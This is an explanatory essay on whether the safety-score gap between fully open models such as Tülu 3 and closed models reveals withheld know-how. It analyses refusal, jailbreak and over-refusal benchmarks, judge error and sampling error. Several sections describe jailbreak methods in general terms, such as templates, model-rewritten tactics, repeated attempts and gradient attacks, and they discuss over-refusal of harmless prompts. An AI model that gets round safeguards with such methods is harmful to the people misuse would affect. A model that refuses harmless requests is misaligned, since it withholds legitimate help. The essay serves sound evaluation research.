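# What the safety gap between fully open and closed language models shows about undisclosed know-how

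## What is being compared, and what is the argument from the gap?

Developers first train a large language model on trillions of words to predict text, until it can continue almost any passage. This base model does not reliably distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and most safety training happens in this phase. Developers want the assistant to refuse requests for help with serious harm, even when a user disguises the request (a jailbreak). They also want it to answer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, and refusing those is called over-refusal.

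The companies behind the best-known assistants publish little about how they make them safe. A smaller group, mostly research institutes, publishes nearly everything. Benchmarks score both groups' models on the same scale. Whether a higher score for the companies' models shows the value of what the companies keep to themselves depends on what each side releases, and on a chain of reasoning that people seldom write out. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses "safety gap" differently, to compare one model's dangerous capabilities before and after someone strips out its safeguards. The term does not have that meaning here.

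### Three degrees of openness

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) splits openness into weights, data and pipeline. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. The pipeline is the code for preparing data, training and evaluation, along with its documentation and often the settings and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

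The developer of a closed model releases none of these. OpenAI, for example, only sells access to GPT-5. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as a system that takes in text, puts it through a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may contain one or more language models, along with filters and other components. So a tester who sends harmful requests to a closed model is testing the whole product, not just a language model.

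An open-weight model comes with its weights and little else. For example, anyone can download Meta's Llama 4, run it in private and retrain it, but Meta does not release the training data or the pipeline.

A fully open model comes with everything others would need to rebuild it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released weights from every stage of training, the pretraining data, separate datasets for each post-training stage, the training and evaluation code, and the training logs. The post-training data is the important part for safety. According to Zingg and colleagues, an open-data developer publishes safety examples, preference pairs, the data behind reward models and reinforcement learning environments, among other things. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026),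 the Swiss team behind the fully open model of the same name, add "open values" to the list and publish the charter that guides the model's behaviour.

The categories have fuzzy borders, and the Tülu 3 models are an important borderline case. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete post-training recipe, meaning the data, methods, settings and order of stages, but applies it to Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining data Meta has not released. By a strict standard the Tülu 3 models are therefore only partly open. However, their entire safety recipe is public, which is what matters for the argument from the gap.

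### Why "open versus closed" usually means something else

Most comparisons of open and closed models use open-weight models, because the strongest downloadable models are open-weight. Their developers disclose nearly as little about training as closed developers do. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no requirements for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 of them on average, and the 14 reproducible ones met 16.07. The most that any open-weight release met was 10, and the fewest that any reproducible release met was 14. None of the 27 open-weight releases gave access to its training code. Part of this difference follows from how the groups were defined, since releases were sorted by access to code and data. The audit also covers only pretraining.

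A cruder indicator for post-training comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of its top 50 models had released their post-training data.

A contest between Llama and GPT therefore compares one private safety recipe with another, since Meta may well have safety data that no outsider has seen. Whoever wins, we learn very little about how far public knowledge reaches. Measuring that requires a fully open model, whose recipe is public. Xu and colleagues concede that such models are increasingly rare and still trail their open-weight peers in capability.

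### How post-training works, and where safety comes in

Tülu 3 is a good recipe to walk through, because Lambert and colleagues published the counts for each stage.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer pairs prompts with the answers it wants and trains the base model to reproduce them. The Tülu 3 mix has 939,344 prompts. The team generally kept answers in public datasets that came from a person or a strong model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new ones where answers were missing or came from a weaker model.

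Safety training starts here, with 110,983 of the prompts, just under 12%. About 11,000 come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply go along with because they are unsafe, incomplete or impossible to answer, plus contrasting harmless prompts, which the team found useful against over-refusal. The other 100,000 are split equally between WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two collections of direct and disguised requests, some harmful and some benign. Without this safety data, the 8-billion-parameter SFT model fell from 93.1 to 74.7 on the six-test safety average (the unweighted mean of six safety tests, higher being better), while most of its other skills stayed roughly the same.

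Preference tuning comes next. Its raw material is pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A developer can use such pairs in two ways. The older way is to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score. If $y_c$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_r$ the rejected one, training adjusts the reward model $r$ to maximise

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

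where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the preferred answer should outscore the rejected one by as much as possible. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model. It keeps the formula and puts in place of $r(x,y)$ the quantity

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. The "reward" of an answer is how much more likely the model has become to give it. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides by the answer's length to counter a known bias towards long answers.

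About 64,000 of the 425,000 prompts they list for this stage come from the same three safety collections. GPT-4o judged the answers, rating each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but surprisingly not on harmlessness. A refusal could beat a harmful answer only if the judge treated refusing as more helpful or honest, which it presumably often did without being told to.

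The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The KL term measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the reference model. The score $R$ can come from a reward model, which lets the developer reward anything the reward model has learned to recognise, including good refusals. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), $R$ comes from a program that checks the answer. In Tülu 3, the program gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

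The 29,946 prompts of this stage cover mathematics and instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", because a program can check these much more easily than it can check whether a refusal was warranted. None of the prompts targets safety. The team trained a reward model, but used it only to initialise the component that predicts future reward. Adding the reward model's scores to the program's made the results worse.

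Other fully open developers use variations of this scheme. Ettinger and colleagues keep the order for Olmo 3 but extend the reinforcement learning to code and general chat. Xu and colleagues put preference tuning after RLVR, then align their 8-billion-parameter model with the charter in a further stage.

### What a closed developer can keep back

Whatever a fully open developer has to publish is something a closed one can withhold. For safety, four things stand out.

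- Safety prompts and the answers to them. Their number matters, and so does where they draw the line, since each example settles whether some borderline request deserves help.
- Reward models and grading rubrics. Lambert and colleagues released their reward model and the instructions they gave the judge. A closed developer can have reward models specifically for safety, and detailed written policies behind them, without showing either.
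- Attack data from red teams (people who set out to break the model) and from ordinary users. Hundreds of millions of people use the big commercial assistants, and some of them try jailbreaks. The Tülu 3 team drew on synthetic attacks, public logs of real conversations and examples that annotators wrote.
- Training infrastructure. Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The latter took about 28 hours on two machines, and DPO took about 4 hours on one. They chose DPO, citing limited resources.

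A closed developer could have any of these. Outsiders can't tell which ones a given company relies on, or how much better its versions are than the public ones.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument from the gap goes like this:

1. The public recipe is the best that public knowledge can do.
2. Closed models score higher than fully open ones on safety.
3. Nothing else explains the difference.
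4. So the difference measures the know-how that closed developers withhold.

Premise 2, that closed models score higher, is a matter of measurement, and checking it means answering four questions. How do the tests score a model's answers for refusal, jailbreak resistance and over-refusal? How far behind the closed models of its day was Tülu 3? Do the open models' scores hold up on held-out tests, whose results the developers did not look at while building the model? How large is the gap to the frontier models of 2025 and 2026?

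The argument depends most on premise 3, that nothing else explains the difference, and this premise is also the easiest to doubt. Testing it requires asking how much of the gap comes from the strength of the base model, and how much from the filters and refusal policy around it. Michaelov and colleagues give a general reason for doubt, which they call the credit assignment problem. Nobody outside can reliably trace a closed system's behaviour to the language model inside it, because hidden instructions, filters and other components sit between the user and the model. If a filter blocks a harmful request, the benchmark records a safe outcome, even though the language model may have had no part in it.

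Chance is another possible explanation for the gap. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) post-trained small models, of up to 1 billion parameters, from separate pretraining runs that shared one data recipe. A jailbreak that broke one of these models did not always break another. If that carries over to large models, a modest difference between two checkpoints on a jailbreak test need not reflect any difference in know-how.

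Premise 1 is that the public recipe is the best that public knowledge can do, but Tülu 3 was not an attempt at the safest possible model. The team chose its preference data mainly to maximise an average of twelve development scores, in which the whole safety suite counted as one score. They decided against reinforcement learning with a reward model because of its cost, though they granted that more tuning might have improved it. They also left out ShareGPT, a popular set of conversations that users had posted online, because its legal status was doubtful. They made none of these choices because they lacked secret knowledge. Testing the premise means finding out which withheld ingredient matters: data, reward models or infrastructure. If a public substitute for one of them raises an open model's scores, the earlier recipe was not the best that public knowledge could do.

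All of that would make the gap overstate the withheld know-how. But public recipes also borrow from closed models, which would make the gap understate it. GPT-4o wrote many of the safety answers in Tülu 3 and judged its preference pairs. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both projects, wrote in *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects newsletter post on the release, that the team distilled the recipes for its main assistants from leading open and closed models. Some of OpenAI's judgement about when to refuse has passed into public data through GPT-4o's answers, although OpenAI has not released the data it trained GPT-4o on. So a small gap could mean that the withheld know-how matters little, or that open developers have copied its results. What the gap shows about undisclosed know-how (the conclusion, 4) depends on which explanation is right, and we cannot tell from the scores alone.

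## How are refusal, jailbreak resistance and over-refusal scored?

Whether closed models score higher on safety depends on what the scores count. For fully open models, most published scores come from six tests that Lambert and colleagues put together for Tülu 3 and that Ai2 kept for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. In each test, the testers send the model a list of prompts, each prompt once, and a judge model labels the answers. On most tests, the score is the percentage of answers with the right label, which is refusal for a harmful request and compliance for a harmless one.

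### The six tests

| Test | Prompts | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful | Refusing |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe, 250 safe lookalikes | Refusing the unsafe ones, answering the safe ones |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful, in jailbreak templates | Refusing |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 harmful, using 13 attack methods | Refusing |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 benign, all in jailbreak style | Refusing the harmful ones, answering the benign ones |
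| WildGuardTest | 1,725, more than half of them benign | Probably any answer the judge labels safe (see below) |

HarmBench is the most straightforward of the six, with direct requests for help with cybercrime, harassment, copyright violation and other harms. XSTest also checks for over-refusal. Its safe prompts, such as figures of speech or questions about violent historical events, share vocabulary with unsafe ones.

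Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger put harmful requests into ready-made jailbreak templates. WildJailbreakTest, introduced in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), is more varied because a language model rewrote each request using one to five tactics collected from logs of real chatbot conversations. Its 210 benign prompts have the same convoluted style but ask for nothing harmful, and at least three people checked each one.

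WildGuardTest was originally a test for judges, and each prompt came with an answer. The Tülu 3 team kept the prompts and collected new answers from the models it was testing.

Three of the six tests overlap, because Do-Anything-Now and the harmful part of WildJailbreakTest both reuse HarmBench's requests. A model that has learned to refuse those requests probably has an advantage on all three.

### What the judge labels

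The judge is WildGuard, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built by training a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model on about 87,000 examples. Given a prompt and an answer, it classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful.

The last two are easy to confuse. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program. A good answer and a refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, so a judge that only looks for harm will miss over-refusal.

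The Tülu 3 suite mostly uses the refusal label. On a harmful prompt, the model scores a point by refusing, and a reply that complies but contains nothing usable counts as a failure. The label for a borderline answer depends on the definition that Rao and colleagues gave their annotators, which counts redirecting the user or declining only part of a request as refusal, and refusing but then helping anyway as compliance.

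WildGuardTest is the puzzle. Lambert and colleagues write that they report refusals on it. Ettinger and colleagues write that for Olmo 3 they report WildGuard's safety label, i.e. whether the answer is harmful. The choice matters because 945 of the prompts are benign and only 754 are harmful. (The remaining 26 appear in neither count, presumably because the annotators could not agree on them.)

The WildGuardTest score reported for Tülu 3 is probably either the share of harmful prompts refused or the share of all answers that the judge considers harmless, so refusing a benign prompt doesn't lower it. The final 70-billion-parameter model scores 98.9. If that were the share of all prompts refused, the model would be refusing nearly every benign request, but it also scores 92.4 on XSTest, which requires answering most of the safe prompts.

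### A model that refuses everything

To see what the unweighted six-test average rewards, consider a useless model that refuses every request.

On XSTest it gets the 200 unsafe prompts right and the 250 safe ones wrong, which makes 44.4. It gets 100 on HarmBench, Do-Anything-Now, JailbreakTrigger and (on either likely reading) WildGuardTest. Its score on WildJailbreakTest depends on how the two parts combine. If they count equally, it gets 50. If the testers pool all 2,210 prompts, it gets 90.5, because the benign prompts are so few. The two averages are

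$$\frac{44.4 + 4 \times 100 + 50}{6} = 82.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{44.4 + 4 \times 100 + 90.5}{6} = 89.2$$

Lambert and colleagues do not give the weights in their description of the test, but they say that they follow *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, which weights the parts equally. One model there resisted 39.6% of the harmful prompts and answered 98.4% of the benign ones, and its combined score was 69.0, the average of the two. Pooling all the prompts would have given about 45. The Tülu 3 results are also consistent with equal weights. Their lowest WildJailbreakTest score is 50.7, from a model that refused only 16% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts. With equal weights, a model that answers all the benign prompts scores at least 50, however badly it does on the harmful ones. So 82 is very likely the right figure, but this is an inference from published scores, and checking the released evaluation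 code would settle it.

A model that refuses everything would average 82, beating Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a usable assistant that scored 75.2. A model that complies with everything would score about 27 if WildGuardTest uses the safety label, since most of that test's prompts are harmless to answer. The practical range is therefore narrower than 0 to 100, and only 17.6 points of it depend on answering harmless requests.

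*WILDTEAMING at Scale* gives a less artificial example. It compares two models trained on general data and harmful requests paired with refusals, one of which was also trained on benign lookalikes. The model trained without the lookalikes refused 54.4% of benign prompts written in jailbreak style, against 1.6% for the other. The two differed little on XSTest, where they refused 10.0% and 8.8% of the safe prompts. The combined WildJailbreakTest score was 72.7 without the lookalikes and 98.4 with them. In an average of six tests, however, that gap lowers the score by only 4.3 points, which a stricter model could easily make up on the other tests.

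Very different models can also have similar averages. Tülu 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, differ by 1.3 points on the average but by more than 25 on Do-Anything-Now.

### How often the judge is wrong

Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard's refusal judgments with human labels using F1. This score combines the share of flagged answers that were refusals with the share of refusals that WildGuard flagged. A perfect score is 100.

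WildGuard scores 88.6 at detecting refusals on WildGuardTest, against 92.4 for GPT-4. On answers to XSTest prompts, WildGuard scores 92.8 and GPT-4 scores 98.1. Searching for stock refusal phrases scores only 66.3 and 71.0 on the two tests. WildGuard is much weaker at judging whether an answer is harmful, scoring 75.4 on WildGuardTest, against 77.3 for GPT-4. If the WildGuardTest score uses the safety label, it relies on this less accurate judgment.

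People also find these judgements hard. Three annotators labelled every item, and Rao and colleagues report their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.72 for whether an answer was a refusal, 0.55 for whether a request was harmful, and 0.50 for whether an answer was harmful. Majority votes settled the disagreements, so many of the labels that the judge must match were close calls.

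What does an imperfect judge do to a gap between two models? Suppose a share $u$ of a model's answers is really unsafe, the judge misses a fraction $m$ of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the safe ones. Then

$$\text{measured unsafe share} = u(1-m) + (1-u)f$$

If a judge passes a share $m$ of violating answers and flags a share $f$ of safe ones, and these rates are the same for two models, the measured gap in their violation rates is the true gap times $(1-m-f)$. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for a different set of judges, on 859 human-labelled answers to jailbreak prompts. The judges passed 16.4% of the violating answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 4.6 points.

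But Maple and colleagues warn that the judges' error rate may vary with the system, the attack and the type of harm, and their results imply that it varies a lot. If the judges flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe for every system, no system could have a measured unsafe share below 37.9%. Yet the measured share under attack averaged 18.65% across all systems.

If a judge's error rates differ between two models, its scores can show a gap between equally safe models or hide a real one. This is a particular concern when comparing open models with closed ones, because WildGuard was trained on answers from a fixed list of models, mostly small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, plus GPT-3.5. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover every pattern of response. Nobody has shown that WildGuard misclassifies the long, partly helpful answers of newer closed models more often than it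 misclassifies Tülu's, but there is little reason to assume that its error rates are the same for both.

### Why scores from two versions don't compare

Maple and colleagues measure how much the share of unsafe answers rises when jailbreaks disguise the same requests. The average rise for text models was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of their benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0.

Maple and colleagues say the lower average should not be read as good news about safety. Between versions they changed the models, the prompts, the attacks and the judge. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average rise of about 21 points, close to the old result. The new average was lower because of a group of large models, three of which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Because the panel changed, the two averages don't show that any given model got safer.

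The same problem affects scores reported under the same test name. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports HarmBench scores from HarmBench's own classifier, which checks whether the answer delivers the harmful content requested. Lambert and colleagues use the same prompts but use WildGuard to detect refusals. A model that gives a rambling non-answer can pass one version and fail the other. As described above, the published descriptions of WildGuardTest for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 also differ. Scores are safest to compare when one team ran all the models through the same code, which is almost never true of the safety figures in a developer's launch announcement.

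### Sampling error

The prompts in a test stand in for a much larger number of prompts that the testers could have written. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ prompts right, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Tülu 3 70B refused 67.7% of the 300 Do-Anything-Now prompts, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.677 \times 0.323 / 300} = 0.027$, or 2.7 percentage points. Its refusal rate on a different 300 prompts of the same kind could plausibly have been anywhere from 62% to 73%.

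The same calculation for this model's other scores gives 1.7 points on JailbreakTrigger, 1.2 on XSTest, 0.8 on HarmBench and 0.3 on WildGuardTest. WildJailbreakTest comes to about 1.3 if its two parts count equally and the model does about as well on both. For the average of the six, the squared errors add up, and the square root of the sum is divided by six:

$$SE_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{2.7^2 + 1.7^2 + 1.2^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.3^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 0.6$$

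Pooling the WildJailbreakTest prompts changes this figure only in the second decimal place. About half of the variance comes from Do-Anything-Now, the smallest test. Each test has equal weight in the average, so one Do-Anything-Now prompt moves it about 13 times as much as one harmful WildJailbreakTest prompt.

If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.9 points, so a difference of less than about 1.7 points could easily be chance. This threshold is somewhat cautious because both models face the same prompts and tend to do badly on the same ones, so part of the error cancels out.

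The formula understates the error. It assumes that prompts are independent, but the 2,000 harmful WildJailbreakTest prompts are variations on a much smaller number of HarmBench requests, so they carry less information than 2,000 separate requests. It leaves out variation between training runs, which matters if two models with the same recipe can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. It also leaves out the judge's mistakes, which more prompts would not reduce. For gaps of 5 or 10 points on the average, sampling error is a minor concern compared with the judge and the weighting.

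### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

All six tests use fixed prompts and give the model each one once. Lambert and colleagues also use greedy sampling, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, so repeating the test gives essentially the same answers. A real attacker who is refused can rephrase, try another approach, or ask again in case the answer changes.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* shows how much jailbreak scores depend on the number of attempts allowed. Its automated attacker kept trying until it got a harmful answer or ran out of attempts. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, it succeeded on 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests and needed 8.6 tries on average. Against Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, it succeeded on 95.0% and needed 2.4. A test that stopped after one try would have made GPT-4 look much safer against this attacker than it was.

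If each try succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-q)^k$. Two weak models that fail on 10% and 30% of single tries are 20 points apart on a fixed test, but an attacker who makes 30 tries has a 96% chance of success against the first and almost 100% against the second. Two strong models that fail on 0.1% and 1% of single tries are hard to tell apart on a fixed test of a few hundred prompts, but after 30 tries the chances are 3% and 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and some requests fail whatever the approach. They still suggest that a small gap between strong models can matter more than a large gap between weak ones.

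Fixed prompts also become outdated quickly. WildJailbreakTest includes a harmful prompt only if it jailbroke at least one of several weak models of the time. These prompts are much less informative about newer models, whose developers have had time to study the same tactics. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret for this reason, though they too send each prompt only once and leave out multi-turn attacks.

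A model can also do well on known attacks by learning to recognize the style of a jailbreak and refusing any prompt written in it, harmful or not. Maple and colleagues list this as one possible reason that some large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Another possibility is that the models or the judges failed to understand the disguised text. In the Tülu 3 suite, the main check for refusing by style is the 210 benign prompts in WildJailbreakTest, which count for 8.3 points of the average.

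Finally, a fixed test is the same for open and closed models, although attackers have more options against open ones. Some of the most effective automated methods compute an attack from the model's internal gradients, which requires its weights. Attackers can use these methods directly on any model they can download, including every fully open one. Against a closed model, they have to work through the developer's service or hope that an attack developed on another model also works.

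## How far behind closed models was the Tülu 3 recipe?

Lambert and colleagues released Tülu 3 in November 2024 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They ran the six safety tests on their own models and on three closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ai2's blog post *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (30 January 2025) announced a third size, with 405 billion parameters. The team compared it with GPT-4o and with DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

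| Model | Type | Results from | Six-test safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | Nov 2024 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | Closed | Jan 2025 | 90.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Public recipe | Nov 2024 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | Public recipe | Jan 2025 | 86.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Public recipe | Nov 2024 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | Nov 2024 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | Jan 2025 | 72.2 (doubtful, see below) |
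| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | Nov 2024 | 69.1 |

Tülu 3 70B was 3.5 points behind Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.4 points ahead of GPT-4o mini. Tülu 3 405B was 4.2 points behind GPT-4o, which had written many of the safety answers in Tülu 3's training data.

The closed models differ from one another far more than the best of them differ from Tülu 3. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo are 22.7 points apart, and OpenAI's three models span 21.8 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored well below the roughly 82 that a model would get by refusing every request. Its age probably explains part of its low score, since the version compared dated from January 2024.

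All four closed models have been retired or are scheduled for shutdown. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku from its own service on 19 February 2026 and recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the substitute, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with GPT-6 Luna as the substitute for both. The scores therefore reflect the models of late 2024. They are also hard to compare with later scores on the same six tests, because Ettinger and colleagues generated Olmo 3's answers with some randomness, whereas Tülu 3 always gave its most likely answer.

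### The headline claims and the safety scores

Lambert and colleagues write in their abstract that Tülu 3 surpasses GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is true of the average of all twelve development scores, where Tülu 3 70B had 76.2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 75.3. Haiku led on safety by about as much as it led on competition mathematics (5.0 points), a reading-comprehension test (4.1) and following precise instructions (3.1).

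The safety gap to GPT-4o stands out more because the 405B model trailed by only half a point on average across the nine other tests (80.0 against 80.5). AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, was the only one where it trailed by more than it did on safety. Ai2 described the model's performance as "competitive or superior" to GPT-4o's, which is fair for the overall average but not for safety. The 405B score may understate what the recipe can do, though, because cost limited how much the team could tune the training settings at that size.

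DeepSeek V3's safety score is doubtful because the published figures for the model contradict each other. Lambert and colleagues give it an average of 79.0 on nine tests without safety and 75.9 with safety included. Its published safety score of 72.2 would lower the average only to 78.3, and an average of 75.9 would require a safety score of about 48. Either one of the published figures is wrong or they come from different runs. Tülu 3 405B scores at least 14 points higher on safety in either case, but the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

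### Could the gaps be noise?

For Tülu 3 70B, the standard error of the six-test average is about 0.6 points. The same calculation for a closed model needs its score on each test, which the team did not publish. We can still put a ceiling on the error. A score on $n$ prompts is least certain when the model gets half of them right, and its standard error is then $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Using that worst case for every test gives

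$$\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{2.9^2 + 2.5^2 + 2.4^2 + 2.8^2 + 1.8^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 0.98$$

The terms are, in order, Do-Anything-Now, JailbreakTrigger, XSTest, HarmBench, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest. (The WildGuardTest term assumes that only the 754 harmful prompts count, and the last term that the two parts of WildJailbreakTest count equally.)

So a difference of more than about 2.3 points between Tülu 3 70B and any other model is unlikely to be sampling error. For two models without per-test scores, such as Tülu 3 405B and GPT-4o, the threshold is about 2.7. Haiku's lead of 3.5 points, GPT-4o's lead of 4.2, and the 70B model's lead of 3.4 over GPT-4o mini all exceed that threshold. The 0.6-point difference between Tülu 3 8B and GPT-4o mini could easily be sampling error.

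These thresholds cover only sampling error, and labeling errors by the judge, WildGuard, are a bigger worry. A lead of 3.5 points is three or four answers in every hundred, and WildGuard probably mislabels more than that. If it mislabeled one model's answers somewhat more often than the other's, the true lead could be near zero or twice as large.

The closed models may also have seen the test prompts in training. Lambert and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, and the overlap they found in public datasets makes it plausible. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, overlaps with 90.3% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts and 75.0% of the JailbreakTrigger prompts. The team left that dataset out of its training and used cleaned versions of several others. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic took similar care. If they did not, the closed models' lead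 looks larger than it really was.

### Strong on plain requests, weak on well-known jailbreaks

The team did publish per-test scores for its own 8B and 70B models and for similar open-weight models. The most useful comparison is with Qwen 2.5, whose larger model nearly matches Tülu 3 70B in average score.

| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 98.5 | 98.9 | 85.0 | 93.1 |
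| HarmBench | 94.7 | 97.8 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| XSTest | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 85.5 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 89.8 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 78.8 | 86.2 | 56.2 | 66.0 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 62.0 | 67.7 | 61.7 | 93.3 |
| Average | 85.5 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Tülu 3 70B refused 97.8% of HarmBench's direct requests but only 67.7% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts. Those prompts reuse HarmBench's requests, so the lower refusal rate comes from the jailbreak templates. Do-Anything-Now accounts for 46% of the points that Tülu 3 70B lost on the six tests, or 84% together with JailbreakTrigger and WildJailbreakTest.

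Qwen 2.5 72B shows the opposite pattern. It refused 86.3% of the plain HarmBench requests and 93.3% of the ones in Do-Anything-Now templates, so the templates seem to have made it more likely to refuse. Its developers may have trained it to recognise these templates, which were old and well known by 2024, but Alibaba has not released the data that would show this. Qwen's resistance did not carry over to more varied jailbreak prompts. It scored 66.0 on WildJailbreakTest, so if it answered every benign prompt there, it refused only 32% of the harmful ones. The same calculation for Tülu 3 70B gives 72%.

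Neither Tülu 3 nor Qwen is clearly better at resisting jailbreaks. Templates copied from a website would work better against Tülu 3, while requests rewritten by a language model would probably work better against Qwen.

Nearly all of Tülu 3 8B's 10.6-point lead over Qwen 2.5 7B on HarmBench comes from its stricter treatment of copyright. Lambert and colleagues report the 8B models' results as percentages for each type of harm, and these fit a set of 320 prompts, 80 of which are copyright requests. By our calculation from these percentages, Tülu 3 8B refused all 80 copyright requests and Qwen refused 48. On the other 240 prompts, which cover things like weapons, cybercrime and harassment, Tülu 3 8B refused 223 and Qwen refused 221.

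Tülu 3 8B also had some weak spots in this breakdown. It refused 79.6% of requests for misinformation, slightly less than Qwen's 81.5%, and 83.3% of those under "general harm", a category with only about 18 prompts. It refused 97.6% of requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, the same share as Qwen. The team did not publish this breakdown for the 70B model, so we don't know whether copyright explains as much of its score.

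### Where did the closed models get their lead?

The paper reports only averages for the closed models, so it is unclear whether Haiku's lead came from resisting jailbreaks or from avoiding over-refusal. The detailed tables in the paper and its appendix cover open-weight models, and the appendix's breakdown by type of harm covers only those with about 8 billion parameters.

Very different models could average 91.8. Only 17.6 of the 100 points depend on answering harmless prompts. With that average, Haiku could have refused every harmful request and 47% of the harmless lookalikes, or answered every harmless prompt and complied with 10% of the harmful ones. The first model would frustrate users, and the second would be much easier to misuse.

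Haiku's average lead of 3.5 points over Tülu 3 70B adds up to 21 points across the six tests. Tülu 3 70B fell a total of 10.9 points short of perfect scores on HarmBench, XSTest and WildGuardTest, so Haiku could have gained at most that much on those three. At least 10 of the 21 points must therefore have come from the three tests written in jailbreak style.

Less over-refusal probably doesn't explain all of Haiku's lead, even though WildJailbreakTest includes benign prompts. If it did, nearly every mistake that Tülu 3 70B made on XSTest and WildJailbreakTest would have to be an unnecessary refusal. Tülu 3 would have had to resist practically all 2,000 harmful WildJailbreakTest prompts while giving in to a third of the Do-Anything-Now prompts, which is hard to believe. So Haiku was probably better at refusing harmful requests, most likely disguised ones. We don't know whether it also refused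 more harmless requests than Tülu 3 did.

Tülu 3 70B would have closed the gap with Haiku's average if it had refused another 63 of the 300 Do-Anything-Now prompts. With Qwen's score on that test, its average would have been about 92.5, higher than any closed model's in the table.

Rerunning the tests would settle the matter, but this is getting harder as companies retire models. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies as one downside of retiring them. It has removed Haiku from its own service, though other companies' cloud platforms set their own retirement schedules. Researchers can still test GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's standard service until the January 2027 shutdown, and they can test the Tülu 3 models as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

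### What could a reader conclude in 2024?

At face value, the table showed a small lead for two of the four closed models. That lead was probably too large to be sampling error, but small enough that judge errors or leaked prompts could explain it.

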